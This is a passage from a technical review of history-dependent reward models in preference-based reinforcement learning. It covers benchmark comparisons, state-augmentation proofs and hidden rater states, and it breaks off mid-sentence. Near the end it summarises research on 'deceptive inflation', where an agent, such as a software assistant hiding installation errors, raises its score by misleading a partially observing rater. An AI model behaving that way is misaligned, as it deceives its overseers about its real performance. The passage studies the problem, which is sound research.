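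The tests covered three groups of four datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion tasks reward a one-legged Hopper or a two-legged Walker2d for moving forward. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. For the first two groups, a score of 0 matches a random agent and 100 an expert, and for Robosuite the score is the success rate. The scripted labels came from a program that always chose the segment with the higher total task reward. All figures average eight runs:

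| Tasks | Labels | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Robosuite | Human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
| Robosuite | Scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

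The strongest result for transformers is on AntMaze with human labels, where the transformer beat the LSTM on all four datasets, and on three of them by more than 19 points. On the hardest dataset, the LSTM scored 0 in every run and the transformer averaged 19.6.

The locomotion averages are much less informative. With human labels, the transformer's entire lead over the LSTM comes from the two Hopper datasets, where the LSTM's scores had standard deviations of 36 and 41 points. On Walker2d, the LSTM was slightly ahead. With scripted labels, the LSTM has the higher average because of a single Hopper dataset, where it scored 86 and the transformer 39, again with very large variation between runs.

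The results with scripted labels also suggest that transformers may not do better only because people's judgments depend on history. A sum of memoryless rewards determined every scripted label, so a memoryless model could have represented them all, but it scored about half as much as the transformer on AntMaze. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history helps the transformer learn a reward that is easier for an agent to follow. This would help even when the labeller's judgments don't depend on the past.

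Two further tests come closer to human judgment. Kim and colleagues compared anonymised pairs of AntMaze trajectories and preferred the agents trained with the transformer to those trained with either alternative, although they had also supplied the labels. They also used 300 comparisons to teach Hopper a double backflip, which requires a reward that depends on the number of rotations so far. An agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn it, and they did not report trying the LSTM.

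### Attention or weighting

The transformer uses attention in place of the LSTM's hidden state and also weights the rewards. Kim and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. The closest available test is in *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its model takes states and actions as two streams, applies causal attention within each stream and then between them, and adds up the resulting rewards without a separate weighting layer. The paper also tests versions that keep only one of the two attention stages.

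Each model learned from 100 human comparisons per task, and each score is the average of five runs. MetaWorld is a set of robot-arm tasks scored by success rate.

| Model | Locomotion | AntMaze | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 69.47 | 17.30 | 63.29 |
| LSTM | 66.88 | 9.42 | 62.44 |
| Preference Transformer | 83.00 | 41.08 | 62.34 |
| Attention within streams only | 71.34 | 37.81 | 62.54 |
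| Attention between streams only | 78.44 | 37.88 | 62.18 |
| Both stages | 88.26 | 56.42 | 73.11 |

On AntMaze, the two cut-down versions achieve about nine tenths of Preference Transformer's gain over the LSTM without importance weights, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from attention rather than weighting. On locomotion, they achieve between about a quarter and three quarters of the gain, so the weights may matter more there. These versions also process states and actions separately and differ from Preference Transformer in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

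The LSTM did worse than the memoryless network in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty with long-range dependencies. The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned, since it came from experiments with thousands of exact returns and here had to learn from 100 comparisons.

### Weights for labels that are not sums

Tang and colleagues' Composite Delayed Reward Transformer (CoDeTr, 2024) has three causal layers followed by a bidirectional layer like the one in Preference Transformer. But it learns from numerical labels on segments, by minimising the squared error. Its weights on the steps add up to the number of steps in the segment instead of 1, so equal weights reduce the score to a plain sum.

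They tested it on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, a fish that has to swim upright and a cart that has to swing up a pole. A label arrived every 5 to 500 steps, and the agent trained with SAC for a million steps. The labels followed the three non-additive rules from the bagged-reward experiments, and a further test used plain sums. These scores on Ant are fractions of the highest possible reward, for delays of 25 to 200 steps and three runs. RRD is the memoryless method with a randomised loss, and the equal-weight transformer is the group's earlier bagged-reward model.

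| How the label combines step rewards | RRD | Equal-weight transformer | CoDeTr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.333 | 0.570 | 0.549 |
| Sum of squares | 0.031 | 0.282 | 0.391 |
| Square of the sum | 0.058 | 0.089 | 0.199 |
| Mostly the highest rewards | 0.219 | 0.467 | 0.532 |

Weights gave no advantage when the label was a sum and helped most when it was the square of a sum. The gain under the last rule is smaller than the variation between runs. The two transformers also differ in that the earlier one predicts the next state as a side task. In a plotted example, CoDeTr's weights stayed near 1 for sums and peaked at the highest rewards under the last rule, as they should.

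RRD scored only 0.031 on the sum of squares, even though it could represent that sum, which needs no memory. As with the scripted AntMaze labels, a transformer's lead over a memoryless method does not prove that the label depends on history. CoDeTr's tests did not include an LSTM.

### Reruns by other groups

Later work has reproduced the transformer's scores more reliably than those of the memoryless network. In *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna and Sadigh carefully tuned a memoryless model on the same human labels and trained it on random sub-sections of the clips. It averaged 87.8 on locomotion and 79.7 on Robosuite, above the 83.7 and 74.7 that Kim and colleagues reported for their transformer. They did not test AntMaze, where the original gap was largest.

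| Comparison | Memoryless, locomotion | Transformer, locomotion | Memoryless, AntMaze | Transformer, AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 62.4 | 83.7 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| *Inverse Preference Learning* | 87.8 | Not rerun | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* | 77.7 | 80.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | 69.5 | 83.0 | 17.3 | 41.1 |

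All four rows use the same four locomotion datasets and labels from the same collection. The transformer's average stays between 80 and 84, while the memoryless network's ranges from 62 to 88. *Hindsight Preference Learning* found that details such as reward rescaling can change the results significantly.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) used comparisons from about 100 paid annotators with no background in robotics instead of the researchers' own judgments. In three runs with IQL, a memoryless network and a transformer modelled on Preference Transformer scored almost the same on AntMaze (55.9 and 56.1). The memoryless network scored higher on locomotion (73.3 to 69.1), but only because of one Hopper dataset. With two other algorithms for learning from recorded data, the transformer had the higher average in every group of tasks, so its advantage depends partly on how the policy is trained.

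*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the latest direct comparison, again favours transformers. It used crowdsourced labels from the *Uni-RLHF* collection for locomotion and AntMaze, labels from ten annotators for MetaWorld, and IQL with five runs. Its model extends the two-stream design of Zhao and colleagues with four "experts", which are separate copies of the second stage. A small network takes the whole segment as input and sets how much each expert contributes to the rewards, so that one model doesn't have to fit the labels of annotators with different standards.

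| Model | Locomotion | AntMaze | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7 |
| Two-stream transformer | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| Two-stream transformer with four experts | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6 |

The memoryless network still scored highest on closing a window, a routine movement that annotators hardly disagreed on. Transformers also lost some of their lead when labels were poor. After Yuan and colleagues reversed an extra 30% of the locomotion labels, a memoryless method that filters out suspicious labels scored 59.8 and the two-stream transformer scored 57.0. The version of the transformer with experts still scored higher than both.

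The size of the main gap is hard to trust, however. On the two AntMaze datasets in this comparison, the memoryless network scored 44.8 and 6.4. In *Uni-RLHF*, a memoryless network with labels from the same collection and the same policy algorithm scored 72.3 and 49.9, higher than any model Yuan and colleagues tested. Their comparison had no LSTM or state-space model, so the most recent evidence on recurrent reward models in this line of work is still the 2024 test by Zhao and colleagues, in which the LSTM had 100 comparisons per task.

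## Training a policy on a reward that depends on history

Kim and colleagues gave their reward models access to the past but trained policies that saw only the current state. This works if the best action never depends on what happened earlier. If the best action does depend on the past, even a perfect reward model cannot produce a good policy, because the agent lacks the information it needs to earn the rewards.

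In the Key task, the key zone lies directly below the treasure zone. Halfway between them, an agent should move up if it has the key and down if it doesn't. A policy that receives only the agent's position has to treat both cases the same way.

The push switch shows how much this can cost. Suppose an episode has ten steps, every step offers a value of 5, and the agent decides each time whether to press. An agent that knows the switch position presses once and earns 50. To a memoryless policy, all ten steps look the same, so it can only press with some fixed probability $p$. After $t$ steps the switch is on with probability $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2p)^t\big)$, which makes the expected return

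$$\frac52\sum_{t=1}^{10}\big(1-(1-2p)^t\big).$$

The highest possible value is about 26, at $p\approx0.87$, so the best memoryless policy earns roughly half of what is available.

Gaon and Brafman tested a more extreme case, in which an agent earns a reward for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. A memoryless agent that always takes the action it rates highest pulls the same lever forever and earns nothing. Agents given the correct memory in advance found the best policy within 100,000 steps.

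Memoryless policies can sometimes do well even when the reward depends on history. In a second test, a robot on a grid earned rewards for picking fruit under conditions that depended on its earlier actions. Memoryless agents sometimes beat those that were learning a memory, because they could follow a good route that never required different actions in the same state. In the Key task, too, an agent could go down one side of the square to the key and then up the middle to the treasure. Gaon and Brafman's preliminary tests suggest that such routes become much less likely in larger environments.

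### Why adding the hidden state is enough

The standard remedy is state augmentation, which gives the policy the reward model's hidden state along with the environment state. The pair $(s_t,h_t)$ is a Markov state, meaning that the next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action. The proof needs two assumptions. The environment must be Markovian, so that it moves to state $s'$ with a probability $D(s'\mid s_t,a_t)$ that earlier events do not affect. The hidden state must follow a deterministic update, $h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$. Then, for any history up to step $t$,

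$$P(s_{t+1}=s',\,h_{t+1}=h'\mid\text{history},a_t)=D(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\cdot\mathbf 1\big[h'=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side contains nothing older than $s_t$ and $h_t$. The same is true of the reward, since

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})=R\big(s_t,a_t,\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The agent therefore faces an ordinary decision problem whose states are pairs, and standard algorithms apply without modification.

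The result holds whether or not the model's rewards and hidden states are correct, so it guarantees that the agent can optimise the model's reward but not that this reward is the true one. It fails if the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next. If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the best action also depends on the time remaining, because an agent with three steps left has no reason to fetch a key it can't use in time.

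In an LSTM, the next hidden state depends on the cell $c_t$ as well as on $h_t$, so the full Markov state is $(s_t,h_t,c_t)$. A GRU has no separate cell, so $(s_t,h_t)$ is enough. Early and colleagues describe adding only the LSTM's hidden state, so the proof applies only approximately to their agents.

### The training loop

The reward model sits between the agent and the environment, and supplies both the rewards and the extra input. One episode runs as follows:

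1. Reset the environment and set the hidden state to its learned starting value, $h'_0$.
2. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on $(s_t,h_t)$.
3. The reward model updates its hidden state to $h_{t+1}$ and computes the reward $r_t$.
4. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$.
5. The program stores the transition, which consists of $(s_t,h_t)$, $a_t$, $r_t$ and $(s_{t+1},h_{t+1})$, and returns to step 2 until the episode ends.

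No one has to label these new episodes, and the model never needs to predict their returns.

Early and colleagues write that the agent observes $s_t$ joined to the updated hidden state $h_{t+1}$. This pair cannot be the input for choosing $a_t$, because $h_{t+1}$ already depends on $a_t$. But they also say that each step computes the hidden state first, then the reward, then the environment state. If the program returns an observation after all three, the agent receives $s_{t+1}$ with $h_{t+1}$, the pair the proof requires. This is the most natural reading, and it fits their published code, which puts the reward model in a wrapper around the environment.

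Receiving the hidden state one step late can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Suppose an agent on the ten-step push switch follows the correct rule, "press if the switch is off", but with this delay. It presses on the first step and earns 5. On the second step its input still shows "off", so it presses again and turns the switch off. On the third step its input shows "on", so it waits and earns nothing. The cycle repeats every three steps, and the agent earns 20 instead of 50.

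### How well the agents did

Early and colleagues tested the loop on their five tasks. For the four navigation tasks, they trained for 400 episodes with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of every available action. For Lunar Lander, where the actions are continuous engine settings, they trained for 800 episodes with SAC. They trained one agent on each of the ten copies of each recurrent reward model, and scored all agents with the oracle rather than the learned reward.

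One baseline gave agents the oracle's rewards and its true hidden state, and the other gave them the same rewards but only the environment state. Agents in the second baseline did poorly even though their rewards were exactly right, which confirms that the policy needs the history too.

Of the three recurrent models, the instance-space LSTM with a skip connection produced the best agents, which came closest to matching those with full oracle access. The models differed most on Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off and hover. Agents learned to collect the maximum reward of 49 for resting on the pad with each of the three models, although those trained with the embedding-space LSTM took much longer. Only agents trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to hover. Their return from hovering peaked at around 200, out of a maximum of about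 450, while agents trained with the other two models almost never earned any.

On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained on the skip-connection model even beat those with the oracle's own rewards and hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest two reasons: the learned hidden states may be easier for a policy to use, and some errors in the learned reward may help the agent. For the second, they point to the best skip-connection model for Lunar Lander, whose rewards differ from the oracle's in three useful ways:

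- The oracle rewards the whole hover zone equally, while the model gives higher rewards in the upper half, where the craft is less likely to drop out of the zone.
- The model gives small negative rewards near the edges of the environment, where an episode may end early.
- Between the pad and the hover zone, the model gives intermediate rewards, which may guide the craft upwards.

These differences could well explain the Lunar Lander result, but they do not appear in Timer, where the learned reward closely matches the true one. The learned reward is zero outside the treasure zone, and its change at step 50 is slightly blurred.

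The scale of the inputs may be a simpler explanation for the Timer result. Early and colleagues define the true hidden state in Timer as the number of steps so far, which rises to 100, while the agent's position stays between 0 and 1. In Lunar Lander, it is the number of steps on the pad, up to 50. The true hidden states in the other three tasks never exceed 1 in size, and neither do those of an LSTM. Learned states therefore beat the oracle only in the two tasks where the oracle's state is a large raw count, and neural networks often train badly on inputs of very different sizes. Repeating the baseline with the count divided by its maximum would test this explanation. Until someone runs that test, the result is weak evidence that learned rewards are better than true ones.

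### When extra history lowered the scores

Kim and colleagues report what looks like contrary evidence. In an appendix, they added historical information to the inputs of the policy and value networks and repeated their tests with human labels. Average scores fell for both types of reward model:

| Reward model | Tasks | Policy sees the state only | Policy also receives history |
|---|---|---|---|
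| LSTM | AntMaze | 24.29 | 19.96 |
| LSTM | Locomotion | 70.98 | 51.92 |
| Transformer | AntMaze | 49.35 | 37.79 |
| Transformer | Locomotion | 83.72 | 76.91 |

But the "history" was a single number, the predicted reward for the previous step, which is a poor substitute for a hidden state. In the Key task, the reward is 0 at every step before the agent reaches the treasure, whether or not it has the key, so the previous reward would not help the agent choose between up and down. On the push switch, a previous reward of 5 shows that the switch was on, but a reward of 0 could mean that the switch was off or that the value was 0.

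History was also of little use to the policy in these tasks. The benchmark scores depend on reaching a goal or moving forward efficiently, and an agent can do both from the current state. Adding history as an input could therefore make training harder with little benefit. Kim and colleagues themselves suspect the training algorithm, IQL, because its designers tuned it for memoryless problems.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. With the LSTM, the score fell from 58 to 16 on one Hopper dataset but rose from 39 to 56 on the other, and scores on both varied widely between runs. The transformer's score on the second dataset also rose, from 69 to 80. The appendix therefore shows that an uninformative extra input can hurt a policy trained on recorded data, but it provides little evidence about giving the agent the full hidden state in a task that requires it.

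### Giving the agent its own memory

A policy can also learn by itself what to remember. In Bram Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), an LSTM agent solved a T-shaped maze in which a signal at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end. AIhub's *Recurrent model-free RL can be a strong baseline for many POMDPs* (2022) describes a modern version with two recurrent networks. The actor (the policy) takes the current observation, the previous action and optionally the previous reward, and outputs an action. The critic also takes the current action and estimates its value. The training error from the policy passes back through both networks' memories, so they learn to store whatever helps the agent get more reward.

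Such agents are now easy to build. SB3-Contrib, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, includes a recurrent version of PPO that resets its LSTM state at the start of each episode.

State augmentation gives the policy a memory that was learned from the labels and already contains what the reward model uses, whereas a recurrent policy has to learn what to remember from rewards. But an augmented policy needs a new hidden state from the reward model at every step, so it cannot run without that model even after training. A recurrent policy can run alone if it doesn't take the previous reward as an input. It can also remember things that affect the environment but not the reward.

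A third option gives memory to the critic but not to the policy. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) studies rewards that arrive at the end of an interval and depend on everything the agent did within it. Algorithms such as SAC train on a replay buffer, a store of transitions from earlier versions of the policy, so a memoryless critic averages over histories that the current policy would no longer produce. In the Key task, for example, if older policies had the key on 20% of visits to the treasure and the current one has it on 90%, a critic trained on the old visits values a step there at 0.2 instead of 0.9. The paper shows that a memoryless critic can also assign credit wrongly when all the data comes from the current policy.

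It uses a critic $Q$ that takes all the steps in the current interval as input, while the policy sees only the current state and how far the interval has progressed. The paper proves that training improves this policy at every round if the reward is past-invariant, meaning that if one continuation of an episode earns more than another after one past, it also earns more after any other past of the same length. Neither the Key task nor the push switch meets this condition. In the push switch, pressing before a value of 5 is better than not pressing when the switch is off, but worse when it is on. Under past-invariance, history can change how much the agent earns but not what it should do, and a memoryless policy is safe only for rewards of this kind.

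In practice, a GRU critic beat plain SAC on many simulated robot tasks with a reward every 15 to 20 steps. A simpler design did better still on the harder tasks:

$$Q=H(\text{earlier steps in the interval})+C(s_t,a_t).$$

The history term $H$ doesn't contain the current action, so it has no effect on how the algorithm improves that action. This made the policy updates less noisy. But it also means that this critic ranks the available actions in the same order whatever happened earlier, so it could not train an agent to act differently depending on whether it has the key.

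### Behaviour unlike the labelled data

An agent with the right inputs can still learn the wrong behaviour if the reward model makes mistakes. Early and colleagues found one in their best model for the Key task. They sent the agent into the treasure zone without the key and kept it there for the rest of the episode. The model's hidden state slowly drifted from the region for "no key" to the region for "key", and the model began to give rewards the agent had not earned.

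They suspect that the training data caused the problem. Their filter ensured that half of the trajectories included a visit to the treasure with the key, but it did not ensure any visits without it. Long stays in the treasure zone therefore almost always coincided with having the key. They suggest that a separate quota for visits without the key might have prevented the problem.

An agent could exploit this drift by going straight to the treasure and waiting. If the drift were fast enough, this would earn more predicted reward than fetching the key first, since it saves the detour. Still, the skip-connection agents came closest to the oracle overall, so the flaw does not seem to have dominated training. Early and colleagues found it by writing an unusual trajectory by hand, and a low average test error would not have revealed it.

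Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a bound on the damage such errors can do. For an agent in a deterministic environment whose dynamics are known exactly, the true return and the return predicted by the reward model differ by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest reward error for any state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. At the $\gamma=0.99$ that Early and colleagues used, a reward error of 0.01 at every step can shift the return by up to 1. The bound is usually pessimistic. In 525 simulated tests, which also included errors in the predicted dynamics, the typical gap was about one sixty-fifth of the bound. But $\varepsilon$ is the worst error anywhere, and labelled trajectories measure only the errors on behaviour they contain. Timor and colleagues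 note that the state in their analysis can include a recurrent summary of the past, so the bound can also apply to augmented states.

They also show why random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Their analysis uses REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that estimates from sampled trajectories how to change the policy. Independent errors that average to zero make this estimate noisier, but the added noise shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. A systematic error $b(s,a)$ instead shifts the average update from the correct direction $g$ to

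$$g+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,b(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. More trajectories do not remove the extra term, which pushes the policy towards behaviour that the model overrates. The drift in the Key model is a systematic error, because the same long wait without the key produces it each time.

### Hidden states that go out of date

The obvious fix is to collect labels on the agent's current behavior and retrain the reward model. Early and colleagues did at most one round of this and expected that more would improve their agents. Kim and colleagues taught Hopper a double backflip in three rounds. Every 10,000 steps, they collected 100 new comparisons, retrained the transformer and recalculated the rewards of all stored steps.

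After the reward model is retrained, recalculating the rewards in the replay buffer is enough if the policy sees only the environment state. With state augmentation, the stored hidden states are also out of date, because retraining can change how the network encodes its memory. One reward model might represent "off" as 0 and "on" as 0.96, and the retrained version might do the reverse. Old transitions would then train the agent to press when the switch is already on.

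The hidden state is a deterministic function of the states and actions, so the program can recompute it exactly by running the new model over each stored episode from the beginning. This takes one recurrent update per stored step, but the buffer has to keep whole episodes in order rather than separate transitions. Gaon and Brafman's agents did the equivalent in 2020. Whenever they learned a new finite-state machine, they ran it over the stored episodes to find its state at each step. Their Q-learning agents also discarded most of their old value estimates and relearned them from the corrected episodes. A neural policy has the same problem, because its weights still reflect the old meaning of the inputs. Training the existing reward model further, instead of restarting from random weights, would probably make that meaning change less.

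Recurrent policies have a version of this problem too. A PyTorch tutorial shows how to store a DQN agent's recurrent states in the replay buffer along with its observations. The agent's own network produces these states, so they go out of date whenever the agent learns, even if the reward model never changes.

Freezing the reward model prevents rewards and hidden states from becoming outdated, but it also leaves the model's mistakes uncorrected. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on people's preferences and their reasons for them, then freezes it and adds its output to the environment's own reward at each step. The policy still receives only the current state.

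## Missing observations and preferences that depend on history

A rater's labels can seem to depend on the past either because the rater's standard changes with what has already happened or because the rater sees something the agent's sensors do not record. Suppose one person scores push-switch trajectories by counting values only after a press, while another watches a lamp that shows whether the switch is on. Both give trajectory A a 5 and trajectory B a 0, so we cannot tell from the labels which person gave them. A reward model with memory fits both people's labels, but memory cannot always supply what a missing sensor would have recorded.

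### The spectator condition

The requirement of Early and colleagues that the hidden state only spectate on the environment amounts to two equations:

$$h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),\qquad P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,h_t)=D(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $D$ gives the environment's transition probabilities. The earlier proof for state augmentation relies on the same two equations.

Their example of a household robot shows how demanding the update and transition rules are. The owner's mood satisfies both if it follows from what the robot did and affects only the ratings. A mood caused by a bad day at the office breaks the update rule, because the robot's records do not contain that cause. An owner who angrily sends the robot out of the room breaks the transition rule, because the mood now affects what happens next.

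When both equations hold, the two explanations are mathematically equivalent. Whether the rater has a switch in their head or sees a lamp that only they can see, each trajectory has the same return and the environment behaves the same way, so the same reward model fits and the same policies are best. Early and colleagues call the choice between the two descriptions a matter of taste.

### A treasure and a lamp

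Suppose a treasure is worth 10 when a lamp is on and nothing when it is off. The rater sees the lamp, but the agent's sensors do not record it.

If the agent's own button presses switch the lamp, as with the push switch, a recurrent model can track the lamp's state with one bit and predict every value exactly.

If a coin flip sets the lamp before the episode and leaves no trace in the recorded states, any prediction $c$ for the treasure has an expected squared error of

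$$\tfrac12\big[(10-c)^2+c^2\big]=25+(c-5)^2.$$

The best prediction is 5, with an error of 25. Since the history contains no information about the coin, an LSTM or a transformer can do no better than a constant.

A prediction of 5 is still right for an agent that cannot see the lamp. Such an agent should choose the treasure over a guaranteed reward of 4. With a lamp sensor, it could take the treasure when the lamp is on and the guaranteed 4 otherwise, earning 7 on average. No reward model can recover the 2 points lost without the sensor.

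A reward model may also rely on misleading substitutes for information missing from its input. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon, and left the food out of the reward model's input. The model put extra weight on a joint angle and two action components that had no bearing on the true reward. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward fed the person properly with the same information missing, so the failure came from the learned reward.

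The problem changes again if the lamp's circuit also controls a door. Suppose a coin sets the lamp, and the door opens on 80% of attempts when the lamp is on and 20% when it is off. After one successful attempt, the probability that the lamp is on is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8,$$

so the treasure is worth 8 on average. After a failed attempt it is worth 2. A recurrent reward model can learn this from labels, because the recorded states show whether the door opened.

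But the agent now needs an estimate of the lamp's state both to value the treasure and to predict the door. The reward model learns only what helps it predict rewards. Once the treasure is gone, remembering the lamp no longer helps with that, even if the agent still has to get through the door to reach something else. The policy then needs its own memory, or the model needs an additional training task such as predicting the next state. *RLAF* (2025) gives its reward function separate inputs for the two kinds of hidden information, a belief about the unseen parts of the environment and the state of a finite-state machine that tracks progress on the task.

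The door is less of a problem if button presses set the lamp. Although the lamp now affects whether the door opens, the same remembered bit gives both the treasure's value and the door's chance of opening, so the agent's position and that bit together form a complete state.

*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies tasks by whether the next observation, the reward or both depend on more than the current step. In its tests with delayed rewards, agents with memory did no better than agents without it, because the best policy still depended only on the current state. History-dependent rewards are therefore weaker evidence than history-dependent transitions that an agent needs memory.

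### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest test is to add the missing sensor and retrain the model. The table gives the lowest possible squared error for the treasure's value if the treasure counts half of the time. In the rows where no lamp affects the rater's judgement, the sensor reads an irrelevant lamp.

| Why the labels vary | Memoryless model | With memory | With a lamp sensor instead |
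|---|---|---|---|
| The rater counts the treasure only after certain presses | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Presses set a lamp that the rater sees | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin sets a lamp that the rater sees | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The rater is inconsistent | 25 | 25 | 25 |

This test requires a guess about what is missing. If neither memory nor the sensor helps, the rater may be inconsistent or may be reacting to something else that nobody has measured. Asking the rater to rate the same recording twice helps distinguish these two explanations, if they do not remember the first rating.

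Another test is to change the order of events while keeping the final state fixed. In a simulator, a tester can build two episodes with the same events in different orders and set the lamp to the same position at the end. If people consistently rate the final treasure differently, the earlier order matters to them. The tester has to fix the whole final environment state, including the parts that the agent does not record, because otherwise the new order might have switched the lamp.

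An easier test is to show some raters the whole episode and others only the last part, then ask both groups to rate that last part. A difference between the groups' ratings suggests that earlier events affect the standard raters use. The lamp has to be visible in the short clip, because otherwise cutting the beginning could remove information the raters need.

Collecting more ordinary labels may not settle the question. Suppose the lamp lights at every press in the recorded data. A rater who values light and a rater who values presses then give the same labels. If someone disconnects the lamp, only the second rater still wants the agent to press. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only those records is wrong at least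 half the time in one of them. The probabilities of choosing the two actions add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most one half. An intervention, such as disconnecting the lamp, or a direct question to the rater can tell the worlds apart.

Ratings from real people show why such tests matter. In the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar environment returns. The paper takes this as a sign of preferences that the environment's reward does not capture, but the ratings are as ambiguous as the feedback in *Pref-GUIDE*.

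### Partially observed reward states

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general theory of raters with hidden states. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model on people's judgements and then using that model to train a policy. The paper's example is a person who becomes amused or frustrated while reading a language model's answer.

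At each step, the person has an internal state $u_t$, which can be random and can depend on everything that has happened, including earlier internal states. The reward $r(s_t,u_t,a_t)$ depends on this internal state. The learner sees only feedback, such as a thumbs up, and not the internal state or the reward. Feedback may arrive during the episode as well as at the end. The visible states still follow memoryless transitions, so the internal state never affects the environment.

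For an agent that acts on the visible history $\tau_t$, Kausik and colleagues prove that averaging over the internal state changes nothing. Replacing the reward with

$$\bar r_t=\mathbb E\big[r(s_t,u_t,a_t)\mid\tau_t\big]$$

leaves the expected return of every policy the same. For the lamp set by a coin, this average is 5. The result extends the equivalence between a rater's mind and an unseen lamp to random hidden states: if two sources give the same average reward after every visible history, the agent should act the same way under both.

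They also show what an agent loses by ignoring the past. In their example, an environment starts in state 1 and then moves to state 1 or 2 at random at every step. An episode earns 1 if the agent takes action 2 until state 2 first appears and action 1 from then on. An agent with memory always succeeds. Without memory, an agent in state 1 at the third step cannot tell whether state 2 has already appeared, even if it knows the time step. This situation arises in half of all episodes, and the two possibilities are equally likely, so the agent fails in at least a quarter of all episodes.

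Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy for an episode-level score may need memory. They still restrict their search to memoryless policies because searching over histories often becomes computationally intractable in long episodes. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible histories.

Kausik and colleagues reduce the data needed by learning the environment's transitions separately, since these do not depend on history. The data needed to learn the transitions grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. The remaining data needed depends on how complicated the history-dependent reward can be. Their guarantees assume that the visible history determines the internal state exactly, which is true of the button-operated lamp but not the coin.

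Feedback during an episode can make a hidden state much easier to learn. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit, but only if all the earlier digits are also correct. With six digits, ten options per digit and clicks that are always audible, finding the combination takes at most 60 attempts. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, it can take a million. A single label at the end would work nearly as well as the clicks if it counted them, so the benefit comes from showing partial progress. For feedback with this step-by-step structure, they recommend value functions that take the history as input and use one network for all time steps, a form that recurrent networks already have.

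### Raters who see too little

In the lamp example, the rater sees more than the reward model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the opposite problem, in which the agent sees the full state and the rater sees only part of it. They assume that the rater has no changing internal state, unlike the person in the theory of Kausik and colleagues. From the observations $o$, the rater forms a belief $B(\xi'\mid o)$ about which trajectory occurred. Ordinary RLHF then learns the return that the rater expects under this belief:

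$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)=\sum_{\xi'}B\big(\xi'\mid O(\xi)\big)\,G(\xi'),$$

where $O(\xi)$ is what the rater sees of trajectory $\xi$.

Suppose the rater cannot see the lamp and believes that it is on with probability 0.8. Lighting it causes a delay worth −3, which the rater notices without knowing the reason:

| Agent's choice | True return | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Light the lamp, then take the treasure | 7 | 5 |
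| Take the treasure with the lamp off | 0 | 8 |

An agent trained on these scores leaves the lamp off. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which an agent raises its score by making the rater overestimate its performance more. They also define overjustification, in which an agent gives up true value to stop the rater underestimating its performance. If the lamp is already on but a doubtful rater scores the treasure at 5, an agent might give up 2 points to show the rater the lamp. Its score then rises from 5 to 8, while its true return falls from 10 to 8.

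They prove that if the policy with the best scores is not truly best, at least one of these problems must occur when it is compared with a truly best policy that scores lower. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. In their main examples, a software assistant hides error messages from a failed installation or fills the log with unnecessary detail to show that an installation worked.

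A rater like this can also seem to have a standard that depends on history. Someone who glimpses the lamp at step 3 may use this to score a treasure at step 50, even if the true reward at each step doesn't depend on history. A recurrent reward model can learn this dependence, along with any false belief behind it. Its error on the labels may then be lower only because it copies the rater's mistakes more closely.

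Knowing the rater's beliefs helps, but may not be enough. If the rater always thinks that the lamp is on with probability 0.8 and scores the treasure at 8, the values $x$ with the lamp on and $y$ with it off must satisfy

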